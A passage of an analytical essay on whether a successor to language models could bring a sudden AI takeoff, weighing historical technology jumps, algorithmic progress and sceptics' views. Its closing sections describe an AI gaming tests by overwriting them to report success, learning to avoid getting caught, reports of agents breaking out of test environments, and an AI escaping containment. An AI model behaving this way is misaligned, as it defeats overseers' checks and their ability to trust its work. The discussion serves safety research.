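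Getting 30 to 300 times more compute could take weeks or years, depending on how much the first skilled version needed. Suppose it learned with as much compute as a brain uses in 30 years, by Carlsmith's central estimate. That would take 500 H100 chips 23 days, and 300 times as much would take 150,000 chips the same 23 days, which is less compute than xAI used to train Grok 4. But if the first version needed 1,000 times as much as a brain, even 30 times more would take 15 million chips for 23 days, about as many as were running worldwide at the end of 2025.

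The Go result does support Byrnes's point about research effort. Between hour 15 and hour 40, the programmers only had to keep the computers running. They did not have to invent anything, and the program did not redesign itself. The same might not be true of a machine that learns science, because Go has a perfect simulator and a clear winner, whereas a biologist has to wait for cells to grow.

The longer history of Go supports Greenblatt's view better. Chess and Go programs took many years to pass through the range of human skill, and programmers got quite good results from human games and rules of thumb. The first AlphaGo, which beat the champion Lee Sedol in 2016, also began by imitating human games. So a mixture of old and new methods reached the top first, and a version using only the new methods surpassed it later.

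Byrnes suggested, with reservations, that the older Go programs correspond to LLMs and the AlphaGo family to the new paradigm. Greenblatt pointed out that, if so, LLMs would be doing a substantial share of human work before the new method arrived, and that the new method would need a year or two and a huge amount of compute to beat the best people.

### Jumps in other technologies

One game is limited evidence. AI Impacts' *Discontinuous progress investigation* (2015, last substantially updated in 2020) looked for sudden jumps across technology in general. Its researchers collected suspected cases from their own reading and from the public, then found data on 38 trends in about 21 areas. For each new record, they calculated how many years of progress at the old rate had arrived at once. For example, if a measure had been rising by two units a year and then rose by 200 in five years, the record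 came 95 years early. They called jumps of more than ten years substantial and those of more than 100 years large.

They found 88 substantial jumps from 63 events, but some of the older trends were so irregular that a big jump was not very meaningful. Only ten events produced a jump of over 100 years that was clearly outside the earlier trend. The researchers had looked for trends that seemed likely to contain jumps, so such jumps are probably rarer in general. Even in this collection, large clear jumps accounted for only about 14 per cent of all progress.

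Features that are not a product's main purpose, such as the size of a ship, averaged 4.6 substantial jumps per trend. Measures close to a product's purpose, such as how much cotton a worker can clean in a day, averaged 0.3, and none of those jumps were large. Christiano would predict this difference, since people try harder to improve what they really want, but there were only six trends of the second kind.

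*Discontinuous progress in history* (Grace, 2020) gives examples of how a new technology can be ahead of the old one in some ways and behind in others. The first transatlantic telegraph cable, in 1858, sent a short message at a speed thousands of years ahead of the trend. But it took 16 hours to send 98 words, so a ship was faster for anything longer than about 1,400 words, and the cable failed after about a month. Nuclear weapons had about 4,500 times the power of TNT by weight, whereas chemists had taken roughly a thousand years to get from explosives with half the power of TNT to ones with twice its power, but nuclear weapons were not clearly a cheaper way to blow things up.

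Aeroplanes are the best precedent for a method that improves for years without affecting the record. In 1903 the Wright brothers' Flyer could do about 30 miles an hour, hardly faster than an ocean liner, and only for hundreds of feet. Planes got faster every year, but this didn't affect the record for crossing the Atlantic until one could fly about 1,600 miles nonstop. When John Alcock and Arthur Brown made that flight in 1919, they averaged about four times the speed of the fastest liner. Byrnes expects AI to follow a similar pattern, with general intelligence as the threshold. But planes were well known by 1919, and armies had used them throughout the war. Someone who watched the right trend could have forecast the jump, as Grace notes of missiles, which crossed the same kind of threshold in 1957.

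Superconductors, materials that carry electricity without resistance when they are cold enough, come closer to what Byrnes has in mind. Physicists had slowly raised the record temperature since 1911, and the accepted theory seemed to rule out anything above about 30 kelvin. In 1986 researchers found a ceramic superconductor that worked at around 30 kelvin, roughly level with the best older materials. The next year another ceramic worked at over 90, and by 1988 the record was about 125.

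This also counts against Alexander's "same rate". The record had been rising by 0.41 kelvin a year, and afterwards it rose by 5.7 kelvin a year. In 14 of the 15 trends where Grace saw a sharp change in the rate of progress, at least one such change coincided with a jump, though she presents this as a quick observation that needs checking. A jump doesn't always start a long run of progress. For example, after the great pyramids, nobody built anything taller for nearly 4,000 years.

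### AlexNet and the transformer

The two most famous changes of method in recent AI look milder. AI Impacts' *Effect of AlexNet on historic trends in image recognition* reports that every team in ImageNet, an annual contest in which programs label photographs, got at least 25 per cent wrong in 2010 and 2011. In 2012 AlexNet, a neural network, got 16.4 per cent wrong, while every other team still got at least 25 per cent wrong. AI Impacts' *Time for AI to cross the human performance range in ImageNet* gives the best error rate in 2010 as 28.2 per cent, so AlexNet made roughly three years of progress in one, well short of the ten years that would count as substantial.

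AlexNet started ahead on the measure that researchers cared about, but its method was much older. A forerunner, LeNet, dates from 1998, so networks of this kind had years to improve before they won the contest. AlexNet beat other programs by a wide margin but still made about three times as many errors as a careful human, whose error rate was 5.1 per cent.

The transformer replaced the LSTM, an older kind of network that processes a text in order and carries a summary forward. A transformer can use every earlier word directly. *Scaling Laws for Neural Language Models* (2020) showed that even on the single task of predicting text, the transformer was ahead only on words later in a passage, while LSTMs did just as well on words near the start.

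The transformer's lead over the LSTM also depended on scale. In *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI*, Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues (2025) trained small models of both types and measured how much compute each needed to reach the same prediction error. The LSTM needed 7.9 times as much compute to reach an easy error target and 29 times as much to reach a harder one. They estimated the gap at about 77-fold for 2017 compute budgets and, by extrapolation, 352-fold for 2023 budgets.

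| Newcomer | Measure | Start, compared with the old method |
|---|---|---|
| Atlantic telegraph, 1858 | Time to send a short message | Far ahead |
| Atlantic telegraph, 1858 | Time to send 2,000 words | Behind |
| Aeroplanes | Speed across the Atlantic | Couldn't cross, then four times faster |
| Ceramic superconductors, 1986 | Highest working temperature | About level, then far ahead in a year |
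| AlexNet, 2012 | Errors in labelling photographs | About three years ahead |
| Transformer, 2017 | Compute needed for the same error | Ahead, by more at larger scale |

The transformer's history looks smooth partly because companies had to build the hardware for it, so its advantage grew year by year as budgets grew. If someone had invented it in 2023, with that year's computers already available, the whole 350-fold gain could have come in a single step. The same discovery can therefore cause a jump instead of gradual progress if it comes after the hardware has been built.

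Gundlach and colleagues also warn that some methods might do worse than existing ones in small tests but better at large scale. Researchers could then reject the right idea for years and be surprised by how well it worked when somebody finally paid for a large run. Only an organisation with a lot of hardware could make such a leap, whereas the discovery Byrnes describes would need little hardware.

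### Would a new method need as many improvements as LLMs did?

LLMs seem to have needed an enormous number of improvements after the transformer. If a new method needed as many, Byrnes's estimate of 30 person-years would be far too low. He argues in *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)* that most of the gains from these improvements did not come from better learning algorithms.

Epoch AI's researchers estimated that LLM training became 22,000 times more efficient between 2012 and 2023. Gundlach and colleagues could account for a factor of 3,360. On a logarithmic scale, 88 per cent of that came from the switch to transformers and a better balance between model size and the amount of data. Both changes improve efficiency more at larger scale, so measured efficiency kept rising after the discoveries because companies trained larger models. Byrnes thinks all the other improvements to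 the core algorithm from 2018 to early 2026 add up to less than a factor of ten.

Byrnes tests this on nanochat, a small recent model that matches OpenAI's GPT-2 from 2019 on a set of reasoning and knowledge tests. GPT-2 cost about $43,000 to train and nanochat costs $73, roughly 600 times less. He suggests that the savings could come from cheaper hardware (a factor of 6), better learning algorithms (5), programming tricks for particular chips (2.5), and better training data (8). These factors multiply to 600, but the split is his guess.

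He expects the long tail of improvements to be shorter next time, because a brain-like learner would not get its abilities from carefully chosen text, so better data would hardly matter. Gains from chip-specific tricks are also limited, since nobody can use more than 100 per cent of a chip. Small training runs would let researchers test ideas much faster. He estimates that a full run would take ten H100s 23 days, so a laboratory with 1,000 of these chips could complete nearly 1,600 a year.

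Byrnes admits that he has never trained an LLM. One reader objected that developers had published more than 40 innovations, of which Gundlach's team had tested only a handful. Byrnes took up some of these points when he rewrote the post, and raised his estimate, which had been between three and five, to ten. A more damaging objection is that his total leaves out changes he can't express as efficiency, such as training models to reason at length. Such training came seven years after the transformer and made much of the later progress in mathematics possible. A late but essential addition like this would slow a takeoff. Byrnes can reply that a brain-like AI would learn to reason without a separate invention, but the history of LLMs can't confirm that.

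The low estimate also has two possible explanations. If thousands of researchers improved the core algorithm only tenfold in eight years, there may have been little left to improve, as Byrnes believes, or the improvements may have been hard to find. In the second case, a new method that started out very inefficient would stay inefficient for decades.

In 2018 Christiano thought that 20 good graduate students from 1990, given the computers, data and ordinary software of 2017, could nearly match 2017's best AI in three years. That is 60 person-years, not far from Byrnes's upper limit. Christiano still expects gradual progress because he doesn't think the field has overlooked a much better method. Anyone who agrees with him about how fast researchers catch up, but thinks the field has overlooked such a method, should expect a fairly sudden takeoff.

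### When each side would be right

Byrnes would be right if three things are true. First, LLMs already do better at everything an incomplete version of the new method can do, even with an LLM's help. Second, the first version to outdo LLMs at something runs on a small share of the world's chips, so its developers can quickly give it hundreds of times more compute. Third, that compute is enough to take it well past human level without further hard ideas, as it was for AlphaGo Zero.

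Greenblatt is probably right if the first impressive version needs one of the largest data centres in the world, because getting more compute would then require new factories or years of work on efficiency. He would also be right if half of the brain's innovations were enough for a valuable product. Companies would sell it, competitors would copy it, and the remaining innovations would arrive one at a time, after the first ones were already in use.

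The new method might also leap past LLMs and then stop for a while. AlexNet beat every other program by a wide margin and was still much worse than a person. An AI that suddenly learned any job as well as an average employee would disrupt the economy and surprise almost everyone, but superintelligence might still be ten years away. Byrnes's argument about imitation is a good reason to expect a jump to the average employee's level. To expect the AI to continue straight past that level, one also has to believe that outstanding scientists mostly have more of what makes the average person able to learn a job.

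## Why do most sceptics of language models expect gradual progress?

Few people both doubt that LLMs will reach AGI and expect a sudden takeoff. The doubt itself is common. In a survey that the Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence published in March 2025, 76 per cent of respondents thought that scaling up current methods was unlikely to produce AGI. But most of the best-known doubters expect whatever replaces LLMs to improve over many years. People who worry about superintelligence usually neither doubt LLMs nor expect a sudden takeoff. In *Foom & Doom 1*, Byrnes guesses that more than 95 per cent of those who work on AI safety and governance think LLMs are on a smooth path to superintelligence.

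The podcaster Dwarkesh Patel holds both opinions. The subtitle of his essay *Thoughts on AI progress (Dec 2025)* describes him as "moderately bearish in the short term, and explosively bullish in the long term". Most other sceptics expect gradual progress for reasons that have little to do with their doubts about LLMs.

### What LeCun expects

Yann LeCun shared the 2018 Turing Award, the highest prize in computer science, for his work on deep learning. According to Brown University's *In lecture at Brown, Yann LeCun discusses a new approach to AI* (2026), he told an audience there in April that almost none of today's AI agents can predict the results of their own actions. He wants to give machines a world model that covers their own actions:

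$$\hat{s}_{t+1} = f(s_t, a_t)$$

Here $s_t$ is the state of the world at time $t$, $a_t$ is a proposed action, and $\hat{s}_{t+1}$ is the predicted result. With a good $f$, a machine can work out where many series of actions would lead and choose the one that ends closest to its goal, even in a situation it has never met.

The difficulty is learning $f$ from video. A language model can assign a probability to every possible next word because there are a limited number of words, but nobody can do the same for every possible next frame of a film of a tree in the wind. In *Learning Abstractions*, a published conversation (LeCun and Manyika, 2026), LeCun proposes ignoring whatever can't be predicted. The ideal gas law, for example, gives a gas's pressure from its temperature and volume without tracking individual molecules.

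LeCun's design is called JEPA, for joint embedding predictive architecture. One network, the encoder $E$, turns a piece of video into a compact description. Another, the predictor $P$, tries to get from the description of an earlier piece $x$ to the description of a later piece $y$. Training reduces the error

$$\lVert P(E(x)) - E(y) \rVert^2$$

If the encoder gives every video the same description, the error is zero but the system has learned nothing. Slides by LeCun (2026) for the Brown lecture list two kinds of remedy for this "collapse". One trains a network to match the descriptions produced by another network, and the other penalises descriptions that carry too little information.

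The design has had some success. Language Log's *AMI not AGI?* reproduces the summary of a 2025 paper on V-JEPA 2, a model that LeCun's colleagues at Meta trained on more than a million hours of internet video. After further training on fewer than 62 hours of robot video, the model could control robot arms in two laboratories to pick up and place objects, with no data from either laboratory. This is far from doing science, as LeCun acknowledges. He calls his goal "advanced machine intelligence", the kind found in animals as well as people, and is known for saying that LLMs are not yet as intelligent as a cat.

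Yann LeCun has no doubt that machines will eventually match people in every domain. At Brown, he said that within five years, at the very best, researchers might be convinced that they were on a good path to human intelligence. On Lex Fridman's podcast in March 2024, he said AGI is "not going to be an event" and rejected the idea that somebody will discover its secret and switch on a machine that has it. Machines would have to learn how the world works from video, remember a great deal, reason and plan. He expected that getting all of this to work together would take at least a decade and probably much longer.

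### The other sceptics

Gary Marcus wants to combine neural networks with explicit rules, stored knowledge and models of how things work. In 2022 he offered Elon Musk a $100,000 bet that AGI would not arrive by the end of 2029. Richard Sutton, a founder of reinforcement learning, objects that LLMs imitate people and have no goals of their own. He told Patel in September 2025 that someone who understood a squirrel would be "almost all the way there" to understanding human intelligence.

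François Chollet, who created the ARC puzzles to test how well AI handles unfamiliar problems, thinks AI must learn to put together a new program for each new problem. In a 2017 essay on why an intelligence explosion was implausible, he argued that systems that improve themselves run into bottlenecks, so their progress is roughly steady. In 2025 he shortened his timeline from ten years to about five, so he no longer expects a long wait.

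Andrej Karpathy, a co-founder of OpenAI, told Patel in October 2025 that AGI was about a decade away. He wanted agents that keep learning and can use a computer properly. *Leading AI Researchers Challenge LLM Scaling Paradigm, Revise AGI Timelines* (2025) reports that he cited a test in which the best agents completed only 2.5 per cent of freelance projects. That figure predates the improvement in agents during 2026.

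*AI as Normal Technology* (2025), by the computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, focuses instead on how long people take to put inventions to use. In *The case for multi-decade AI timelines* (2025), Ege Erdil, then a researcher at Epoch AI, also relies on bottlenecks, but mostly in the supply of computing power and data.

| Who | What is missing | When | How suddenly | Date of statement |
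|---|---|---|---|---|
| LeCun | World models, memory, planning | A good path within five years at best | Gradually, with animal-level AI first | 2024 and April 2026 |
| Marcus | Rules, knowledge and reasoning added to neural networks | Not before 2030 | Presumably gradually, since several parts are missing | 2020 and 2022 |
| Sutton | Goals, and learning from experience | 25% by 2030, 50% by 2040 | Unclear | 2015 for the dates, 2025 for the rest |
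| Chollet | Building new programs for new problems | About 2030 | No explosion | 2017 and 2025 |
| Karpathy | Continual learning, reliable computer use | About 2035 | Gradually, with little visible change in economic growth | October 2025 |
| Narayanan and Kapoor | Mostly time for people to adapt | Large effects over decades | Gradually | April 2025 |
| Erdil | Computing power, data and many separate abilities | Remote work automated around 2045 | Gradually, then very fast economic growth | April 2025 |
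| Ruthenis | A few insights | 2030 to 2040 | Less than a year | March 2025 |
| Byrnes | The brain's learning algorithm | 2030 to 2050 | Two years at most | June 2025 |

The gradualists disagree with Byrnes and Ruthenis about what happens after someone finds the missing parts. Long timelines don't distinguish the two groups, since Chollet and Karpathy expect AGI sooner than Byrnes's latest dates, and Erdil's date is inside Byrnes's range.

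### If several things are missing

LeCun expects gradual progress mainly because he thinks AI needs several advances. That is a good reason to expect advanced AI to take a long time, but a weaker reason to expect it to arrive gradually.

Suppose that five ideas are missing and researchers look for all of them at once. Each has the same chance of turning up in any year, and takes ten years to find on average. The expected wait for the full set is

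$$\frac{10}{5} + \frac{10}{4} + \frac{10}{3} + \frac{10}{2} + \frac{10}{1} \approx 22.8\ \text{years}$$

Suppose advanced AI requires five ideas. The first arrives after two years, but the last comes ten years after the fourth. During those ten years, researchers can refine the first four ideas while computers improve. If each idea makes AI about 20% better, progress is gradual. But if the first four do little without the last, the final discovery could bring many years of improvement at once.

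LeCun's ingredients partly depend on one another. A machine can't plan without some way of predicting results, and it can't plan far ahead without concepts at several levels of detail. But even an incomplete world model is useful. LeCun mentions systems that predict the shapes of proteins or the flow of air over a wing, and a robot that can only tidy a room would have many buyers. Byrnes agrees about robots, so the two mainly disagree about how far such products would be from superintelligence.

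The number of stages matters less if the last one is short. A cat's cortex has roughly 250 million neurons and a person's has about 16 billion, or 64 times as many. If a human-level machine needed the same algorithm as a cat-level one and 64 times the hardware, the hardware would have to double six times, which would take three and a half years at the seven-month doubling time that Epoch AI reported in January 2026. A company whose cat-level machine used only a hundredth of its chips would already have enough.

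More neurons may not be enough, since elephants have larger brains than people but can't do physics. But Sutton's remark about squirrels suggests that he doesn't expect the step from a squirrel's intelligence to a scientist's to be very difficult. If he is right, progress could be long and gradual until AI matches a squirrel, then reach the level of a scientist quite soon afterwards. His view of what is missing fits the takeoff Byrnes expects better than the one LeCun expects.

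Karpathy has a more practical reason for expecting slow progress. He worked on self-driving cars at Tesla, where a good demonstration came years before a dependable product. In his experience, each additional nine of reliability, from 90 to 99 per cent and then to 99.9, takes about the same amount of work. Steady work can still abruptly change which tasks a machine can finish. A job of 100 steps succeeds almost never at 90 per cent reliability per step, 37 per cent of the time at 99, and 90 per cent of the time at 99.9. Karpathy's rule makes it unlikely that AGI will suddenly follow from a demonstration, unless the new method also learns to correct its own mistakes, as people do.

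### Does the physical world slow learning down?

Unlike an LLM, a machine that learns by acting has to wait for the world to respond, and current methods need a lot of practice. Transformer notes that Waymo's driving system had covered more than 200 million miles on real roads and billions more in simulation, while a teenager in Florida can get a licence after 50 hours of supervised driving. If the successor to LLMs learns like Waymo's system, it will spend years collecting experience.

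Experience can accumulate in parallel, though. A person who is awake 16 hours a day gets about 175,000 hours of experience in 30 years. Ten thousand robots would collect as much in 17.5 hours, and they could all share what any of them had learned. A great deal of video also already exists. V-JEPA 2 learned from a million hours of it, which is about 170 years of waking life.

Some lessons can't be divided up like this. Ten thousand robots can't find out in a day whether a drug is safe after five years, or whether a business plan will survive a recession. A new AI might therefore be slow to become good at medicine or management. But this would not slow it down in mathematics, programming or the design of better learning algorithms, where experiments run on computers. The argument is therefore a stronger reason to expect delays in reaching superhuman ability in particular fields than to doubt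 a jump in general ability. It also assumes that the new method needs as much data as the old ones, whereas LeCun and Sutton are both looking for one that needs less.

### Can one group get there in secret?

LeCun thinks AGI is too hard for a small team. In LeCun and Manyika, he argues that researchers need others to check their results because it is easy to fool oneself, and that a problem that can be solved in secret was probably not very difficult. He dismisses companies that promise ten people working behind closed doors will produce AGI within a few years. His own approach, JEPA, is public, and according to his slides, a search for it finds more than 1,300 papers from a growing worldwide community.

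This is a good argument against a jump confined to one group, at least if the discoverers keep publishing. It doesn't rule out a jump in ability, because one person may add the last piece to a public body of work built by thousands. Byrnes himself expects progress to AGI to come through researchers who try out toy models and publish them. He thinks that shortly before takeoff the new method will probably have a status like that of probabilistic programming, a way of writing programs that reason about uncertainty, which wins on a few benchmarks and has keen supporters but gets almost no attention from anyone else. Open publication might make takeoff faster in calendar time, because more people could improve the method as soon as they saw that it worked.

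LeCun says a published idea can take five to 30 years to change an industry, as deep learning did. Yet by his own account, practically every speech recogniser on a mobile phone used a neural network within 18 months of the first papers showing that deep learning improved speech recognition. The improvement was far smaller than the one Byrnes predicts. The researchers who made it were open about their work, but the change was still sudden for anyone who hadn't been reading the papers.

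### Is intelligence a single quantity?

Several sceptics reject the idea of a machine that passes human intelligence at some definite point. LeCun says human intelligence is specialised, since a $30 gadget can beat most people at chess. He also cites the "no free lunch" theorems, which prove that no learning method can be good at every possible problem. Chollet argued in 2017 that intelligence is always ability in a particular environment, so a bigger brain would not be enough to make a person capable of every task.

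Sceptics who expect gradual progress are right that AI does not surpass people at everything at once. It surpassed them at arithmetic decades ago, and in 2026 it was ahead of them in much of mathematics but still needed help with long projects. If abilities arrive one by one, their average level rises smoothly even if each one arrives suddenly.

But the theorems cover every conceivable problem, and most of those are noise that nobody would want to solve. The world has regularities, and one kind of brain has learned law, plumbing and quantum mechanics. If researchers found an algorithm with the same breadth, its abilities would tend to improve together because they would all depend on the same learning process. LeCun prefers the term "superintelligence" to AGI, and he accepts that machines will surpass people in science. His point about specialisation is a fair objection to the word "general",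 but it is little evidence of how fast AI will progress.

### How much does slow adoption matter?

Narayanan and Kapoor distinguish between inventing a method, building products with it and getting people to use them. Each stage has its own delays. Electric motors, for example, did little for productivity until owners had rebuilt their factories around them, which took about 40 years. Hospitals, courts and power stations are even slower to change because mistakes there are dangerous. Karpathy similarly expects AGI to leave economic growth at its usual rate of about 2 per cent a year, as computers and mobile phones did.

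LeCun gives examples of much faster adoption. After neural networks became the best method of recognising images in 2013, they were in wide use within months, and cars with automatic emergency braking followed within a few years. These were easy cases because the new software fitted into products that people already wanted. Replacing a radiologist is harder because it involves law, insurance and trust.

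Byrnes thinks nobody would have to adapt AGI to each industry. Economists expect people to spend years on that work, and believers in LLMs expect AI to do it. When someone starts using a new kind of remote-controlled robot, no research project is necessary, because the operator improves within a few hours. An AI that learned as people do could start a job in the same way. Nobody would have to build a special product for every hospital, though the AI would still need permission to practise medicine.

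Slow adoption is evidence against a sudden effect on the economy, but not against a sudden jump in ability. A laboratory could have a superintelligence while the economy was still growing at 2 per cent. Byrnes expects this, because he doesn't think the new AI will be in use at all before it becomes superintelligent. Narayanan and Kapoor answer that ability is different from power, and that an AI can do little harm if people control what it has access to. If they are right, a jump would be less dangerous than people fear, but it could still happen.

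### Erdil's bottlenecks

Erdil's case for long timelines doesn't depend on a missing insight, so it would still hold if LLMs turned out to have no ceiling on their abilities. He starts with the skills AI still has to learn. Tasks that people find effortless, such as keeping track of a messy situation or moving around a room, have often been the hardest for machines, because those skills evolved over a much longer period than the ability to do algebra. He expects each missing skill to require much more computing power and suitable data. He also extrapolates the trend in AI revenue, which was still a tiny share of global wages in 2025.

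He doubts that AI researchers could make up for scarce hardware by thinking harder. Research needs both ideas and experiments. One simple way to express this, which is not Erdil's own model, is to let $R$ be the amount of research labour and $C$ the computing power for experiments, with both equal to 1 today:

$$\text{rate of progress} = \frac{2}{1/R + 1/C}$$

If AI multiplies $R$ by a million and $C$ stays the same, progress is only about twice as fast. For progress to be ten times as fast, $C$ must grow at least fivefold, so an intelligence explosion would have to wait until chip factories produced more chips.

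This is the strongest of the gradualist arguments against a jump in ability, because it concerns AI development itself. But it depends on experiments needing a lot of computing power. If the missing method can learn on about ten chips in a couple of weeks, as Byrnes expects, there is already enough hardware for an enormous number of experiments, and $C$ is not scarce. Erdil's argument therefore works well against recursive self-improvement in LLMs, but less well against a new method that needs little computing power. He would reply that nothing in the history of AI suggests that such a method exists, since the big advances have come with more computing power.

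He expects decades of gradual improvement, then an extraordinary acceleration once AI can replace most human labour. He and his colleague Tamay Besiroglu have argued that the economy could then grow many times faster than it does now.

The events of 2026 have made the slower forecasts less plausible. Most people did not expect that a technology decades away from automating remote work could prove the Riemann hypothesis with a mathematician's help. But Erdil can point out that mathematics is the sort of thing he thought would be easy to automate, and nobody has yet put an AI in charge of a whole company.

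### Can a late takeoff be smooth?

Sandberg thought it hard to argue coherently for an intelligence explosion that is both late and smooth, because hardware would accumulate while everyone waited for the right software. This objection applies much more to some sceptics than to others.

The argument from surplus hardware doesn't apply to Erdil at all. He thinks advanced AI depends partly on hardware that doesn't exist yet, so there is no surplus. It also doesn't apply to Narayanan and Kapoor, who don't predict an explosion and describe delays that would remain however many chips existed. Chollet doesn't predict an explosion either, and he no longer expects advanced AI to come late. Karpathy expects people to fix many ordinary faults in systems that already run on the available hardware. Advanced AI would then arrive late and gradually, as it would if it required Forethought's many hard steps.

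LeCun's expectation of gradual progress is harder to defend. He told Manyika that reaching superintelligence is a scientific question and not a matter of scaling up or engineering resources, which is Sandberg's condition for a large overhang. While LeCun's colleagues look for "a few conceptual breakthroughs", other companies are filling data centres with chips that could run the result. He can still expect a smooth takeoff if each breakthrough is useful by itself, or if a complete world model needs as much hardware as the largest LLMs. The first is plausible, for the reasons that apply to robots and proteins. The second is possible, since video contains far more data than text, but it fits badly with his hope that AI will learn as efficiently as an animal. Marcus has much the same problem, because if explicit rules and stored knowledge make AI more efficient, as he hopes, they also make it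 cheaper to run many copies of it.

### What if their own research worked?

Byrnes and Ruthenis think these sceptics underrate their own research. In *A Bear Case*, Ruthenis suggests that the approach he fears might be a new "neurosymbolic" one, which combines neural networks with explicit reasoning. Marcus has recommended this kind of AI for years.

In *“The Era of Experience” has an unsolved technical alignment problem*, Byrnes agrees with Sutton and David Silver that the most powerful future AI will have less in common with LLMs than with MuZero, a 2019 DeepMind program that learned to predict the course of a game and plan ahead. He strongly disagrees that making such an AI follow human wishes would be straightforward. He had earlier written a similar reply to LeCun.

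LeCun's list of requirements describes a machine that learns how the world works, remembers, reasons, and plans towards distant goals in situations it has never seen. He also expects it to be curious, by which he means that it notices where its predictions are uncertain and tries things out there, much as babies throw toys off a high chair to see whether they all fall. A machine that did all of this as well as a person could teach itself a new science or run a company, and if it ran on cheap hardware, there could soon be a million of them.

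LeCun says that even if AI systems become smarter than the scientists they work for, "we will still be their boss". He compares them to PhD students, but concedes that students are meant to become independent eventually. He thinks engineers can build in control from the start. Interviewed by Forlini (2026) for *AI 'godfather' Yann LeCun has 'zero concerns' about human extinction*, he blamed bad design for the year's incidents of AI agents breaking out of their test environments and called them "totally preventable". Engineers can learn from such failures while the systems are still weak if AI advances gradually, but may get no useful practice if it advances as suddenly as Byrnes expects.

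The sceptics can reasonably answer that research seldom simply "works". V-JEPA 2, for example, works well enough to pick up cups. LeCun has spent more than a decade trying to get machines to learn from video, and he says AI has proved harder than people thought throughout its 70-year history. Byrnes and Ruthenis have no system to show that the remaining steps would be quick. But a history of unexpected difficulty is evidence that the discovery will come late, and much weaker evidence of how long machines would stay at the level of a cat once they reached it.

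## What should be done before such a discovery?

Engineers usually make a new technology safe by running weak versions of it, seeing what goes wrong and fixing it. If Steven Byrnes is right about brain-like AI, they will have two years at most for this, and perhaps only a single training run. Until then, the most capable systems they can practise on will be LLMs, which he thinks work too differently from brain-like AI to teach them much about it. They also won't know when to start, because the new method will still look unimportant.

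In *Foom & Doom 1*, Byrnes concludes that before the method even seems relevant, people must solve technical alignment, the problem of giving an AI the goals its makers intend, and have procedures for testing a powerful AI in a sandbox, a sealed-off computer environment. He doesn't think it matters much for planning whether AGI is five or 25 years away, since people already plan that far ahead for infrastructure and retirement.

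### Would safety work on language models carry over?

Byrnes explains his doubt in *Foom & Doom 2*, also from 2025. He thinks LLMs mostly behave decently because they learned to continue text written by people, who mostly behave decently. To illustrate this, he supposes that a model's chance of producing a difficult proof is $10^{-50}$ before any training, 0.1 per cent after it has learned to predict text, and 30 per cent after all its later training. On a logarithmic scale, imitation would account for 95 per cent of the improvement. The numbers are guesses, but they illustrate why he thinks later training mainly selects among habits the model has already picked up from people.

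A brain-like AI would get its goals from a reward function, the part of the program that scores what happens and so determines what the AI learns to want. If it saw a man queue for ice cream, it would learn that queueing leads to ice cream, but it wouldn't learn to care about manners or the man. Programmers would have to write a reward function that made it care, and nobody knows how. The obvious attempts have loopholes. For example, an AI rewarded when its code passes a set of tests can replace the tests with a line that always reports success. If people reward good behaviour, the AI may learn to behave well or just to avoid getting caught misbehaving, and the rewards will be the same in both cases.

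The AI would also keep learning while it worked, so a test in January might not show what it could do in June. Spot checks would be difficult too. If an AI has spent six months building up a company, a supervisor can't judge one of its decisions without learning most of what it has learned.

Ryan Greenblatt replied that many techniques should transfer, including training on human ratings, interpretability (working out what happens inside a neural network) and control (limiting the harm an AI can do even if its goals are bad). He also expects developers to build LLMs into any new system. Leibo and colleagues give this reply some indirect support. They report that a large community is already trying to add continual learning, better memory and robust decision-making to frontier models, and they count these as developments of the current paradigm. If these efforts succeed, LLM developers will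 face some of Byrnes's problems before anyone discovers a new method.

Of the three techniques, control has the best chance of transferring, because a locked-down computer is useful whatever kind of AI is running on it. Even so, a system that keeps learning may eventually find a way out. Interpretability might need new tools, but researchers would know what kinds of question to ask. Training on human ratings looks least likely to transfer. In an LLM, it makes small adjustments to behaviour copied from people, and developers limit how far it can change the model. In a brain-like AI, rewards would have to create all of the behaviour, and a strong learner would exploit every mistake in the ratings.

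### What can researchers prepare?

Byrnes wants developers who have a working brain-like AI, but still need to write its reward function, to find a good literature on what to write. In *My AGI safety research*, his review of 2025, he describes two rough plans. Developers could give the AI a specific desire, such as wanting to obey or to invent a better solar cell. But its concepts would change as it learned, and nobody can be sure what the desire would then lead it to do. They could instead give it something like the innate drives that make people kind. He thinks both plans have severe problems that may have no solution.

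Byrnes has worked mostly on the drives. *Reward Function Design* gives humans as the reason for hope, since they seem to prove that some reward functions produce agents who aren't ruthless. Byrnes guesses that the genome's instructions for compassion and following norms amount to dozens or hundreds of lines of code. Adam Marblestone agrees in *Asterisk* that some of the most useful ideas for alignment will come from studying how the hardwired part of the brain teaches the part that learns.

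Byrnes's *Notes on technical alignment via human-like social drives*, from July 2026, focuses on two drives. "Sympathy Reward" makes people feel good when their friends are happy. On its own, it might lead a superintelligence to strap everyone to a table and put them on a heroin drip. "Approval Reward" makes people want others to think well of them, and it develops into pride in being honest or helpful. Byrnes would leave out the related drives that make people enjoy an enemy's suffering or want to pick fights.

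Even the good drives could go wrong in a machine. The machine might care as little about people as most people do about bacteria, or waste resources on the welfare of teddy bears. Its desire for good outcomes might gradually overpower its desire to be honest. Byrnes also worries that people are honest partly because they might get caught, which a superintelligence would have little reason to fear. This is the most serious weakness in the argument from human kindness, because no human has ever had as much power over everyone else as a superintelligence could have.

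Nobody can yet test such a reward function on the AI it is meant for. Researchers can look for loopholes using simpler agents that play games, but an agent that plays Go has no relationships in which it could betray anyone. The work still takes few resources, and Byrnes has called for a research field devoted to it in *We need a field of Reward Function Design*. He argues that the work is worthwhile even to people who doubt his view, because nobody knows what form AGI will take. Safety researchers should therefore prepare for several forms, he says, and far fewer of them are preparing for this one than for LLMs.

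### Could AI do the safety research?

Many safety researchers hope to give much of their work to AI, but Byrnes doubts that brain-like AI could help in time. An AI with bad motives would at best try to impress people with its safety proposals, and people are often impressed by proposals that wouldn't work. Even an AI with good motives would come too late, because he expects that by the time it could contribute to alignment research, it would find inventing superintelligence much easier. Inventing superintelligence would take only a little more trial and error, whereas alignment requires people to anticipate problems that nobody has seen.

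He is happy to get help from LLMs but expects them to remain ordinary tools. At the end of 2025 he was using them to find typos and write short scripts, and he said their advice on his drafts was usually bad.

LLMs' work in mathematics in 2026 suggests that they can now do much more. They could look for loopholes in a proposed reward function, build simulated worlds to test it in, or go through decades of papers on the hypothalamus. People would still have to judge the results. A computer can check a proof that a program has a certain property, but nobody has managed to express caring about people as a mathematical property. Progress towards a better learning algorithm is easier to score, so if the market decides how LLMs are used, they may speed up the discovery more than the preparation. That is a reason to use them for preparation now.

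### Would it be safer to hurry?

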